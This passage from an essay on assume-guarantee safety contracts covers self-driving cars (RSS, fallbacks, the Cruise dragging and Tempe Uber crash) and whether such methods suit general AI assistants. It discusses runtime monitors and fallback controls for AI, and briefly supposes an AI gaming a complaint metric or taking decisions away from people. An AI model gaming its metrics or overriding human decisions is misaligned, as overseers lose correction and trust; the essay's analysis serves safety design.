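The same problem appears step by step in Dalrymple and colleagues' lower bound on the chance that a guaranteed-safe AI stays safe, (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here ε is the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, and n is the number of steps. Even if the model is wrong at only one step in ten thousand, the bound falls to about 37 per cent over 10,000 steps, which a system taking ten steps a second completes in under 17 minutes. Raising the bound to 99.9 per cent over the same number of steps would require an ε of about one in ten million.

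The 37 per cent is a minimum, and the system won't necessarily cause harm the other 63 per cent of the time, since a wrong model often has no bad consequences. But the bound holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. If ε is only an average over all journeys, the guaranteed minimum is 1 − *n*ε, which in this example is zero. The distinction matters because breaches come in clusters. A car on an icy road is much more likely to meet one at the next step than its yearly average suggests.

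### Why the breach rate depends on the system

Like ε, P(not *A*) depends on the system's policy π, not just on other people, so we should write it as P_π(not *A*). A value measured under one policy may not hold under another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator validated on one driving policy may be inaccurate for another. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. They then change the policy, and once in a hundred million times the new one does something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may not model how people react to that action, because the old policy never took it. Its prediction for the new policy would then be wrong by more than one in a billion.

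A table of breach rates has the same weakness. The recordings described above mostly show how people behave around human drivers, who often leave short gaps. A car that keeps 70 or 80 metres clear at highway speed may tempt more drivers to move into the space. If ten drivers an hour did so, and one in four left too little room, as in Esterle and colleagues' recordings, the car would face 2.5 breaches an hour. If a designer assumes that the car ahead may brake harder, that assumption will be breached less often, but the longer gap it requires may lead more drivers to cut in too closely.

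A manufacturer can partly address this by counting breaches of the assumption around its own cars after they go on sale, and again after each change to the driving software. This measures the correct probability, P_π(not *A*) for the policy in use. But rare breaches take a long time to count, and the cars already rely on the assumption in the meantime.

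## What must a system do after another agent breaks an assumption?

A plain assume-guarantee contract requires nothing of a system once another agent has broken the assumption. If a car's contract assumes that the driver in front won't brake too hard, and that driver does, the car could accelerate into them without breaking its contract. Designers who want a low P(*H* | not *A*), the chance of harm after a breach, have to add duties that still apply when the assumption fails.

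Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) goes further than a plain contract, because a car must follow its "proper response" whatever the front driver does. The proof that this response prevents a collision still assumes that the front driver brakes no harder than a set limit. RSS's fifth rule also requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

### The fifth rule at work

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s with the safe distance of 69.9 metres between them. The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 and stops in 45 metres. The rear car now has 114.9 metres to stop. If it brakes at the promised 4 m/s² after its response time of 0.3 seconds, it needs 126.1 metres, so it hits the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). With the same response time, braking at a little over 4.4 m/s² would have prevented the collision, and braking at 8 m/s² would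 have stopped the rear car in 67.6 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an *evasive manoeuvre* for dangerous situations in which the other driver has not responded properly. The car looks for a path that avoids a collision and ends at a safe distance, assuming that the other driver carries on as before. For example, it assumes that a braking vehicle will keep braking at the same rate until it stops. The manoeuvre is *legal* if it starts in a way that respects the car's duties to everyone else and stays within the general limits on acceleration and braking. If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must make one.

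This duty matters even more when someone cuts in. If a driver in the next lane drifts towards the car, the basic proper response requires that driver to stop drifting but lets the car hold its course. Under the fifth rule, the car must brake or move away if the other driver keeps drifting.

The legality condition prevents one breach from causing another. The rear car may brake at 8 m/s² because the driver behind it already allows for that. If it braked at 10 m/s², it would break that driver's assumption, just as the front car broke the rear car's.

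Whether hard braking works in this example depends on how the designers chose the gap. A self-driving car that commits to braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4 can follow as close as 19.7 metres, as the earlier comparison showed. The next table shows what happens to each car when the one in front brakes at 10 m/s².

| Promised braking | Gap | Rear car brakes as promised | Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
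| 4 m/s² | 69.9 m | collides at 9.5 m/s | stops with 47 m to spare |
| 7 m/s² | 19.7 m | collides at 11.3 m/s | collides at 6.8 m/s |

The longer gap would be enough even if the front car stopped instantly, because a rear car braking at 8 m/s² needs only 67.6 metres. With these values, the same is true at any starting speed the two cars share, because the promised braking is half the assumed maximum. A car whose promised braking is close to the most it can do gets a shorter gap, but has little braking in reserve if another driver breaks an assumption.

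In a single lane, the car with the shorter gap cannot avoid the crash by braking at 8 m/s² or less, so it has no legal evasive manoeuvre and the fifth rule does not apply. Braking at 10 m/s² would prevent the crash, but RSS's definition excludes it even when the road behind is empty. Braking at 8 instead of 7 would reduce the energy of the impact by nearly two thirds, but RSS does not require this because the definition covers only manoeuvres that avoid the collision. A designer who wants to limit injuries would need a further rule about reducing the severity of a crash.

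There is also no proof that an evasive manoeuvre will work. It relies on a guess that a driver who has just broken one limit will keep doing the same thing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the duty to evade as a "best effort".

### Layered contracts

Designers can keep a proof after a breach if they also prove a smaller guarantee under a weaker assumption. Let (*A*₁, *G*₁) be the original contract and (*A*₂, *G*₂) the weaker one, so that *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₂ and *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₂. In a *layered contract*, the same component *M* must satisfy both:

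M ∩ A₁ ⊆ G₁ and M ∩ A₂ ⊆ G₂

The 69.9-metre gap supports a contract of this kind. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², the rear car is guaranteed to avoid a collision without braking harder than 4 m/s². If the front car may brake at any rate, the rear car is still guaranteed to avoid a collision, but it may have to brake at 8 m/s². So if the front car breaks the stronger assumption, the passengers are somewhat less comfortable but nobody gets hurt.

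This changes the calculation of risk. If *G*₂ already rules out the harm *H*, then

P(H) ≤ P(not A₂) + P(H | A₂)

and breaches of *A*₁ no longer appear in the bound. Designers can therefore let comfort or speed depend on assumptions that people often break, and let safety depend only on assumptions that people rarely break.

In their guaranteed-safe AI proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should satisfy a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, in the scenarios it was designed for. Outside those scenarios, a backup system should maintain a smaller core specification. The backup may have several levels, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Phan-Minh and Murray's contracts also change when an assumption fails, and they describe an automatic procedure for generating such contracts together with systems that satisfy them.

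The purchasing agent could have a layered contract too. Its original guarantee against large losses depends on the finance officer rejecting orders that lack a second quotation. A second layer could guarantee that the agent never commits more than a fixed sum in a week, even if the officer approves every order. The company might still lose money, but the limit on its losses would not depend on the officer.

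A system has to prepare for the weaker assumption while the stronger one still holds, because a breach could come at any time. A car following at 19.7 metres satisfies the original RSS contract, but once the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s², it is too late to lengthen the gap.

### Detecting the breach

A layered system also needs a way to detect that an assumption has failed. Dalrymple and colleagues propose *runtime monitors*, programs that check the world model's assumptions during operation and trigger the backup if one seems to be failing. For some AI systems the backup could be to shut down, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this is unsafe for the controller of a moving car, which needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. They also suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe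 mode. This limits how far into the future the assumptions have to hold.

A monitor that compares the front car's braking with the assumed limit can detect a breach only after it has begun, so the system must be able to stay safe despite the delay. The 69.9-metre gap makes this possible, because the rear car could brake at 4 m/s² for about 4.3 seconds before it had to switch to 8 m/s². Other breaches are harder to detect in time. If the front car is driving too close to a stationary vehicle that it hides from view, the rear car can detect the breach only when the front car swerves. If the assumption is that something will *eventually* happen, a monitor may never be able to detect a breach.

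Monitors also make mistakes. If a monitor reports a breach that hasn't happened, the system may abandon *G*₁ when it is still required to meet it. If the monitor misses a real breach, the system may fail to deliver *G*₂. For a car on a dry road, the first mistake means some unnecessary hard braking and the second may mean a crash, so it makes sense to tolerate many false alarms. Fewer would be tolerable if the fallback were itself disruptive or dangerous.

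### Handing over control

The simplex architecture, which Hasuo proposed using for RSS, is a standard way to switch from an advanced controller to a simple fallback. Seto, Krogh and colleagues described it in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems while they are running. Designers must prove that the switch always happens early enough.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* gives a logic for such proofs. It extends the earlier logic for driving manoeuvres by separating what the car assumes from what it guarantees. A statement has the form

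A : [P] α [Q] : G

As before, α is the manoeuvre, *P* is its starting condition and *Q* is its goal. If *P* is true at the start and the assumption *A* holds throughout, α finishes with *Q* true. The guarantee *G* holds at any given moment if *A* has held up to that moment.

The logic then adds a program that runs α as long as some condition *C* is true and otherwise switches to a fallback β. To prove a guarantee for the combination, designers must show that whenever *C* fails, the car is in a state from which β is safe. In a single lane, for example, the decision module must hand over to β while the car still has enough room to brake. If the advanced controller has no guarantee of its own, the safety of the whole system depends on this handover.

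If control can be handed back, the two controllers could alternate forever and the car would never finish its manoeuvre. The paper suggests either limiting the number of switches, or making each period of fallback last a minimum time and forbidding any return to the advanced controller after a deadline. Its pull-over system also uses a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away, so that a tiny change in distance doesn't trigger a switch.

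The paper tests these ideas on the emergency stop on the hard shoulder. The advanced controller, a research prototype from the carmaker Mazda, repeatedly generates many short paths and chooses the best. The first fallback is the controller that reaches the shoulder if the other vehicles keep a constant speed, and the second is the one that only avoids collisions.

In one simulation, the car starts at 14 m/s, 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s and 180 metres from its stopping point. The car begins accelerating to merge in front of a vehicle in the next lane, but the vehicle ahead brakes at 3 m/s², which breaks the constant-speed assumption. The collision-avoiding controller takes over and brakes. Once the vehicle ahead has finished braking, the car resumes its original plan and reaches the shoulder. In another run, the stopping point is 120 metres away and the vehicle ahead brakes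 for two seconds. Merging in front is no longer safe, so the car slows down, merges behind the other vehicle and still reaches its stopping point.

None of the simulations ended in a collision, and the car reached the shoulder whenever the other vehicles did not brake. This is useful evidence that the program implements the proof correctly. It is weaker evidence of how the system would cope with reckless drivers, because the simulated vehicles broke the constant-speed assumption only by braking. The collision-avoiding layer replaces that assumption with one that drivers are more likely to respect, that vehicles behind the car keep a safe distance. The stronger guarantee did not need this second assumption.

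### Planning an escape in advance

The fallback in these examples is a fixed response, such as braking at a certain rate. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) at the Technical University of Munich instead have the car compute a new escape path as it drives. They present this as a way to guarantee "legal safety" in any urban traffic situation, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users behave lawfully.

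The car calculates every position that other road users could lawfully reach over the next few seconds, including people who may be hidden from view. It looks for a *fail-safe trajectory*, a path that avoids all those positions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. If the main planner's path would lead to danger, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory instead. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW, some with simulated vehicles and pedestrians. The safety layer let the car follow only safe paths, even when the main planner was designed to ignore everyone else on the road.

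When another driver breaks the law, the guarantee no longer applies, but the car can adjust its prediction. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) treats each traffic rule as a separate limit on where another road user might go. The software can switch off each limit individually, so the car can stop relying on a rule that somebody has broken. It can also repeat the calculation fifty times a second. Koschi and Althoff found the prediction robust to rule violations in their experiments. This is encouraging in practice, but it can't be proved in general, because once the car allows for unlawful behaviour, it may have no safe path left.

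RSS deals with the same problem by using a single predicted future for the driver who broke the rule. That prediction gives the car something definite to plan around, but it could easily be wrong. Planning for every movement the driver could now make is safer, if some path avoids them all. A car could look for such a path first and use the single prediction only if there isn't one.

Other researchers have built the same kind of protection around different planners. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory, which a separate program checks against the worst-case positions of other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a large language model make driving decisions but verifies them before the car acts, so a poor decision doesn't invalidate the safety guarantee. The guarantee covers anything other road users might do within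 the assumed traffic rules, but a driver who breaks one of those rules can still invalidate it.

### How well can a car respond to other people's mistakes?

For *Replaying real life* (2021), the robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced one of the vehicles involved with a simulated car running its software. In 52 of the 91 simulations, the simulated car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and it avoided the crash every time by driving normally and obeying the rules of the road.

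The other 39 simulations are more relevant here because someone else made the first mistake. According to 9to5Google, the simulated car avoided 82 per cent of these crashes without hard braking or an urgent evasive manoeuvre. In another 10 per cent, all at intersections where a vehicle turned across its path, it made the crash less severe. In the remaining three simulations (8 per cent), it neither avoided the crash nor made it less severe.

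These results suggest that much of the protection against other people's breaches comes from how a car drives before the breach. A car already at a sensible speed and distance may only need to slow down gently. The results do not give a value for P(*H* | not *A*), because Waymo selected crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid. A representative sample would include the far more common breaches that human drivers handle without crashing, some of which the software might handle badly.

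Quartz (2026) reports that over more than 220 million miles in five cities, Waymo's cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That figure combines crashes the cars started with crashes that others started. When two vehicles collide, usually one driver makes the first mistake. A fleet that never made the first mistake, but was only average at avoiding other people's, would therefore still have about half as many of those collisions as human drivers. The much larger reduction suggests that Waymo's cars also respond well to other people's mistakes. The cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

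### When the fallback causes the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the car moved off again and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

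The human driver made the first mistake. Under a plain contract that assumed nobody would throw a pedestrian in front of the car, the car would have done nothing wrong, even while dragging her. That verdict is clearly wrong, because the car could have avoided dragging her by staying where it was, even if it had no chance to avoid hitting her.

RSS would not have filled this gap, because its proofs are about preventing collisions. Hasuo, for example, proves the single-lane rule for a manoeuvre that ends when the car either stops or collides. The fifth rule also applies only while the car can still avoid a crash.

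Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to pull over as a fallback, which is sensible in many situations. But a fallback is safe only if its own starting conditions are met, and for pulling over, those include that nobody is under the car. A rule to always stay put after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would be dangerous on a railway crossing. Designers therefore have to specify what the car must check before it moves, and what it should do if its sensors can't tell whether somebody is trapped.

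## Does the reformulation move harm onto people who agreed to nothing?

A system can keep a promise never to be *responsible* for harm either by preventing the harm or by *responsibility shifting*, where the contract assigns the harm to somebody else and nobody prevents it. The people harmed often never agreed to the contract. A pedestrian, for example, has no agreement with a carmaker and may not know what assumptions about pedestrians are built into its cars.

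Suppose a town's taxis have 100 collisions a year, and the taxi drivers are responsible for half of them. A self-driving fleet replaces the taxis and keeps a guarantee that it will never be responsible for a collision. But it brakes so abruptly, always within the permitted limits, that other drivers run into it 110 times a year. The town now has ten more collisions a year than it had with the taxis.

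Changing the assumed braking limit can also shift responsibility, even if nobody drives differently. Suppose the self-driving car is guaranteed to brake at 7 m/s² and is following 19.7 metres behind another car at 30 m/s. If the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s², the cars collide. With an assumed limit of 8 m/s², the driver in front is responsible, despite probably never having heard of the limit. With the German rule's limit of 10 m/s², the self-driving car is responsible because it should have been 31 metres back.

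*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar effect when a car joins a highway. Leung and colleagues calculated which positions and speeds are unsafe, first treating both cars alike and then making the merging car more responsible for avoiding a collision. The two sets of unsafe states differed substantially. Ships and aircraft have agreed rules for such encounters, but Leung and colleagues found no agreement on how to choose the assumptions for cars, so for now whoever writes the assumptions also decides who is responsible.

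### From blame to duty of care

The December 2017 version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) centers on the *blame time* of a collision, which is the last moment before the collision when the situation changed from safe to dangerous. A car that failed to respond properly after that moment is responsible. The October 2018 version renames this moment the "danger threshold" and presents the rules as an interpretation of the duty of care, although "blame time" still appears in a few definitions.

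This changes the purpose of the rules from assigning blame after a collision to governing how the car drives beforehand. The later version also states a broader aim, that a car should compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. But the test of responsibility is much the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold a road user responsible for an accident if it did not comply with its proper response.

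Mobileye has a good defence against the charge that RSS shifts harm onto others. It requires the model to match human judgement, and changed it where it did not. It rejected the simple rule that the car behind is always at fault, because the car in front might roll backwards down a hill. In the 2017 version, if the model clears the self-driving car of blame, people should clearly agree. In doubtful cases the model may blame the car, which makes the car more cautious. RSS's fifth rule also covers crashes that others start. Mobileye writes on its website that a car with right of way "should not allow a crash to happen just because others violate those principles".

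This rules out the crudest kind of shifting, in which a car drives into anyone who breaks a rule. But in one of RSS's own examples, a pedestrian facing a red light waits at a crossing. An approaching car may drive at normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after 0.3 seconds needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 11 metres from 40 km/h, so driving more slowly would save some pedestrians. The harm attributed to the car is zero at either speed, however, so the specification gives its designer no reason to choose the lower one.

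Most people would probably blame the pedestrian. Matching human judgement therefore can't remove the problem, because people judge blame by comparing what each party did rather than by the number of casualties.

The verdict can also depend on a calculation that few people will check. In another example, a pedestrian is running along a residential street at 10 km/h. If a car enters the runner's path far enough ahead and the runner doesn't stop, the runner is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the necessary distance at about 15 metres, but their formula gives only about 5 metres with the response time and braking rate they use. If the runner were 10 metres away, the car would be responsible under the first figure and the runner under the second.

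Sometimes the rules assign responsibility for the harm to nobody. For example, a car may swerve at the last moment and the one behind it may hit a hidden stationary vehicle, injuring the people inside. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may be clearly responsible for such an accident.

### What the rules permit

*Algorithmic Ethics* examines such consequences with its logic of obligations and permissions, in which the future branches into possible histories, each with a numerical value. One action beats another if it leads to better histories whatever the other agents do. An agent *ought* to ensure something if every unbeaten action guarantees it. An agent is *permitted* to ensure something if it is not obligated to ensure the opposite.

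One result concerns the rule that drivers should never take right of way. A natural translation is that a car ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or everyone else has given way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, it then ought to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable because it doesn't control them.

*Algorithmic Ethics* replaces this rule with one that a car ought not to proceed unless it has been granted right of way, and adds a duty on the whole group to let somebody go. But the repair seems incomplete, because "do not proceed unless granted right of way" still means "either do not proceed or be granted right of way", so the same theorem applies to the sliding car. A rule written to restrict one agent can then become a demand on the others when that agent loses control.

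The other result concerns the star-shape calculation, in which a car considers its duties towards each neighbour separately. Suppose a car brakes repeatedly for no good reason. The car behind it brakes too, and a third car runs into the second. Most people would partly blame the first driver, but RSS does not hold a car responsible for a collision between two others. In the logic, not refraining from an action when one could have is equivalent to doing it. *Algorithmic Ethics* concludes that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between others.

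The logic adds little here, since any set of rules permits whatever it does not forbid. The translation also omits RSS's fourth and fifth rules as too vague, but including the fifth would not have changed this result, because its formal definition covers only collisions involving the car itself. The third driver must have been following too closely, as a defender of RSS could point out, but Esterle and colleagues found that drivers often do. A car that brakes needlessly exposes other people to a risk that its own guarantee does not cover.

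### Learning who gives way

Instead of deciding responsibility in advance, designers can try to learn it from how people drive. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start with a safety margin between two cars that must not shrink too quickly. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two cars' contributions to preserving it. Each consists of the effect of that car's own steering and acceleration, plus half of whatever slack the situation already provides. The margin is safe if *c*₁ + *c*₂ ≥ 0. Each car then receives a share of responsibility, γ₁ or γ₂, and must satisfy

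c₁ ≥ γ₁ and c₂ ≥ γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ ≥ 0

A share of zero for both means an even split, and a negative share means a car may do less than half. Adding the inequalities shows that the pair is safe if both cars meet their shares. If one car's share is negative, the other's must be positive by at least as much. The definition also requires each car to have an available action that meets its share.

Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the shares of responsibility from recordings of traffic in Boston. It generally gave more responsibility to a car behind another than to the one in front, as most people would. In 120 simulated runs, they compared the learned shares with an even split and with a worst-case rule that made the car safe whatever the others did.

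| | Worst case | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving that broke the rule | 44.0% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The learned shares were as safe as the worst-case rule and much closer to how people drive. Their advantage over an even split is less certain, because in 120 runs they led to one violation and the even split led to three.

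Responsibility shares learned from recorded driving reflect custom, which can be unfair. Cosner and colleagues point out that the recordings do not show whether drivers acted by choice or because they had to. They deal with this by assigning as much responsibility as the recorded behaviour allows. A driver who always yields out of fear will therefore look the same as one who accepts a duty to yield. Their model leaves out pedestrians, but a similar model trained where pedestrians habitually jump out of the way could assign them the responsibility for doing so.

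Someone still has to interpret the shares of responsibility once they are known. Cosner and colleagues analyse a crash in which a car turns onto a road in front of another, which keeps accelerating and hits it. They find the turning car irresponsible but the other "ultimately culpable", and acknowledge that this reading is subjective.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software contained an assumption about where people cross, although nobody had certified the car under an assume-guarantee contract. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The road had a crosswalk about 110 metres away, and according to Just Auto, signs warned pedestrians to use it.

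The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed, she was roughly 110 metres away. A car with the response time and gentle 4 m/s² braking of the earlier examples needs about 60 metres to stop. But the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports.

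RSS would not have excused the car, because it requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who steps out without priority if there is still room to stop. Better software could probably have braked for the pedestrian. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The NTSB, which does not assign blame, found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety procedures, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking, and its system relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in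 2023 and received three years' probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of an impact. One of the paper's main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied instead on an instrument that misled them.

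The Uber operator fits the description less well, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But very few people can watch a road closely for hours while a machine drives. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation, and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

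The same thing could happen to the finance officer who checks the AI purchasing agent's orders. If the agent sends 500 orders in an eight-hour day, the officer has less than a minute for each. The contract would make the officer responsible for every bad order that got through, even though nobody could check that many properly.

The law could counter this by placing the duty on the manufacturer. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, propose treating a car's computer as a driver with a duty of care and holding the manufacturer responsible for the computer's negligence. An injured person would then need to show that the car drove negligently by the standard for human drivers, but would not need to find the fault in its software. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they also argue that a good average safety record is not enough if the cars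 transfer risk to vulnerable people. The human-driver standard would have helped in Tempe, where a careful human driver would probably have braked, but it is too low for a machine that notices things no human could.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a different way of assigning duties. He argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

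Suppose 400 people a day cross a road away from its crosswalk, and collisions with self-driving cars cause $100,000 of harm a year. Using the crosswalk would take each person three extra minutes, which adds up to 7,300 hours a year, and would prevent all the harm. If an hour of their time is worth $10, that costs $73,000. Alternatively, the cars could slow down on this stretch, which would cost their passengers $20,000 worth of time and prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

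| Arrangement | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost | Harm attributed to the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars assume that people use the crosswalk, but nobody does | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Same assumption, and half of them do | $36,500 | $50,000 | $86,500 | $0 |
| Same assumption, and everyone does | $73,000 | $0 | $73,000 | $0 |
| Cars have a duty to slow down and answer for what remains | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |

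The last arrangement is by far the cheapest overall, but it is the only one in which the cars are responsible for any harm, so a manufacturer that minimised attributed harm would prefer any of the others. Even perfect obedience by the pedestrians would cost more than twice as much as slowing the cars.

Calabresi's principle has a weakness, because its answer depends on how much each person's time is valued. If the people crossing are poor and an economist values their time at $2 an hour, the detour costs only $14,600 a year, and the pedestrians become the cheapest avoiders because their wages are low. The principle is therefore more useful for identifying wasteful assignments of duty than for proving that an assignment is fair.

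### When the system foresees more than the people around it

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the principle by asking which party is best able to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. As AI systems get better at predicting what people will do, that party will more often be the AI.

Under a formula that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose that someone steps in front of a car at a certain spot once in ten million passes, that a collision would cost $1 million, and that slowing down costs 50 cents. The expected loss is 10 cents a pass, so the car need not slow down. Now suppose the car detects someone walking towards the kerb while looking at a phone, and estimates the chance at one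 in a thousand. The expected loss is now $1,000, so it should slow down. A contract that simply assumes pedestrians stay on the pavement would treat both cases alike.

The law has long limited how far people may use others' mistakes to excuse harm they cause. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey tied up on a public road, and a wagon ran it over. An English court ruled for the owner because the wagon driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care.

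A reasonable rule for AI would require a system to stop relying on an assumption once it has good evidence that the assumption is false. If the purchasing agent notices that the finance officer has approved each of the last 200 orders within two seconds, it should no longer count on the officer to catch a missing quotation, and it can obtain the quotation itself.

Such a rule has several problems. Developers could escape the duty by building systems that don't look for evidence, so it would have to include whatever a system could easily have found out. People may also take less care if they know the machine will protect them. If anyone could stop traffic by stepping into the road, the cars might hardly move. And an AI with a duty to prevent every mistake it foresees would have a reason to take decisions away from people. This last problem is smaller if the duty covers only the system's own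 conduct. The purchasing agent may then have to hold back an order, but it would not have to manage the officer.

Proof also becomes harder, because "act on whatever you foresee" does not reduce to a few measurable quantities as RSS's duties do. Designers could keep the fixed limits as a minimum and add specific signs that cancel an assumption, much as Koschi and Althoff's software stops relying on a traffic rule that somebody has broken. Each sign would need its own definition, and the system would still miss any sign that nobody had listed.

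### Testing for shifted harm

The simplest test is to publish total harm next to attributed harm. If the harm attributed to a fleet falls to zero while total harm stays level, the fleet has probably shifted responsibility instead of preventing harm. Waymo's figures on serious crashes pass a version of this test, because they include crashes that others started. They would still leave out a collision that a Waymo car provoked between two other cars. To detect such collisions, a city would have to compare all collisions on the same roads before and after the fleet arrived, allowing for other changes in traffic.

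Designers should also check that anyone given a duty can perform it. This resembles the condition that Aminof and colleagues set for assumptions, but for people the check has to include what they know, how quickly they can react and how long they can concentrate. RSS's example of a standing pedestrian uses a response time of half a second. A small child or somebody who cannot see the car may need longer, so a limit based on a typical adult assigns them a duty they cannot meet. In the Tempe case, the NTSB thought drugs had possibly impaired Herzberg's judgement, and any realistic assumption about a city street at night has to allow for people in that condition.

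It also matters whether the people who bear a duty had any say in it. Mobileye describes the group that wrote IEEE's standard on assumptions as open to companies across the self-driving industry. Those companies have useful expertise, but they also benefit from assumptions that let their cars drive faster or closer to others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set the limits, which is better in this respect because a regulator can publish a draft and hear objections from pedestrians and cyclists. But consultation works only for assumptions that somebody has published, and the assumption in Uber's software became widely known only after the crash.

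## Which features of traffic does the method depend on, and does general AI have them?

Mobileye designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) for roads, and its proofs rely on features of traffic that other settings may lack. Six of these matter most:

- A car can measure everything the rules refer to. The single-lane rule needs only the gap, two speeds and four fixed limits.
- People agree on what counts as harm, because anyone can recognise a collision.
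- Harm follows action quickly. In the earlier example, a car braking gently from 30 m/s stops within eight seconds, so the proof need not look further ahead.
- Duties split into pairs. A car can work out what it owes each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit.
- Stopping is usually a safe fallback.
- Other drivers have abilities similar to the car's, and the car has little influence over them.

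An *open-ended AI system* is one whose tasks, tools and counterparts can change after certification, such as a general assistant that writes programs, sends messages and spends money for any customer. Some of its tasks have some of these features, and developers can create more of these features by restricting what it does.

### Measuring the situation and defining harm

Some of an assistant's actions are as easy to measure as a car's speed. A payment has an amount and a recipient, and a file has a list of people who may open it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that guaranteed-safe AI could start with such simple limits, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in a permitted place. A small program can enforce such a limit without analyzing the AI it restricts.

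Advice is much harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers could measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises hard for few complaints may find ways to avoid them without giving good advice.

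Better measurement won't always help. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the standards of safety-critical engineering to AI and borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's division of the world into physical things, mental states, and products of thought such as the highway code. Ordinary sensors detect only physical things, while most of our dealings with each other involve the other two. For example, if someone asks a language model to rewrite an essay, a safety check may be unable to distinguish helping a foreign student with their English from helping a plagiarist, because the essay could be identical in both cases.

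People also disagree about whether a blunt remark or a risky investment counts as harm, though everyone agrees that a death or a stolen pension does. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that engineers can often specify safety for a whole system when they can't specify it for the parts, as with a car whose camera has no definition of "pedestrian". A general assistant has the opposite problem, because the payment service and the database it uses may have exact specifications, but the requirement for the whole assistant is something like "do no harm".

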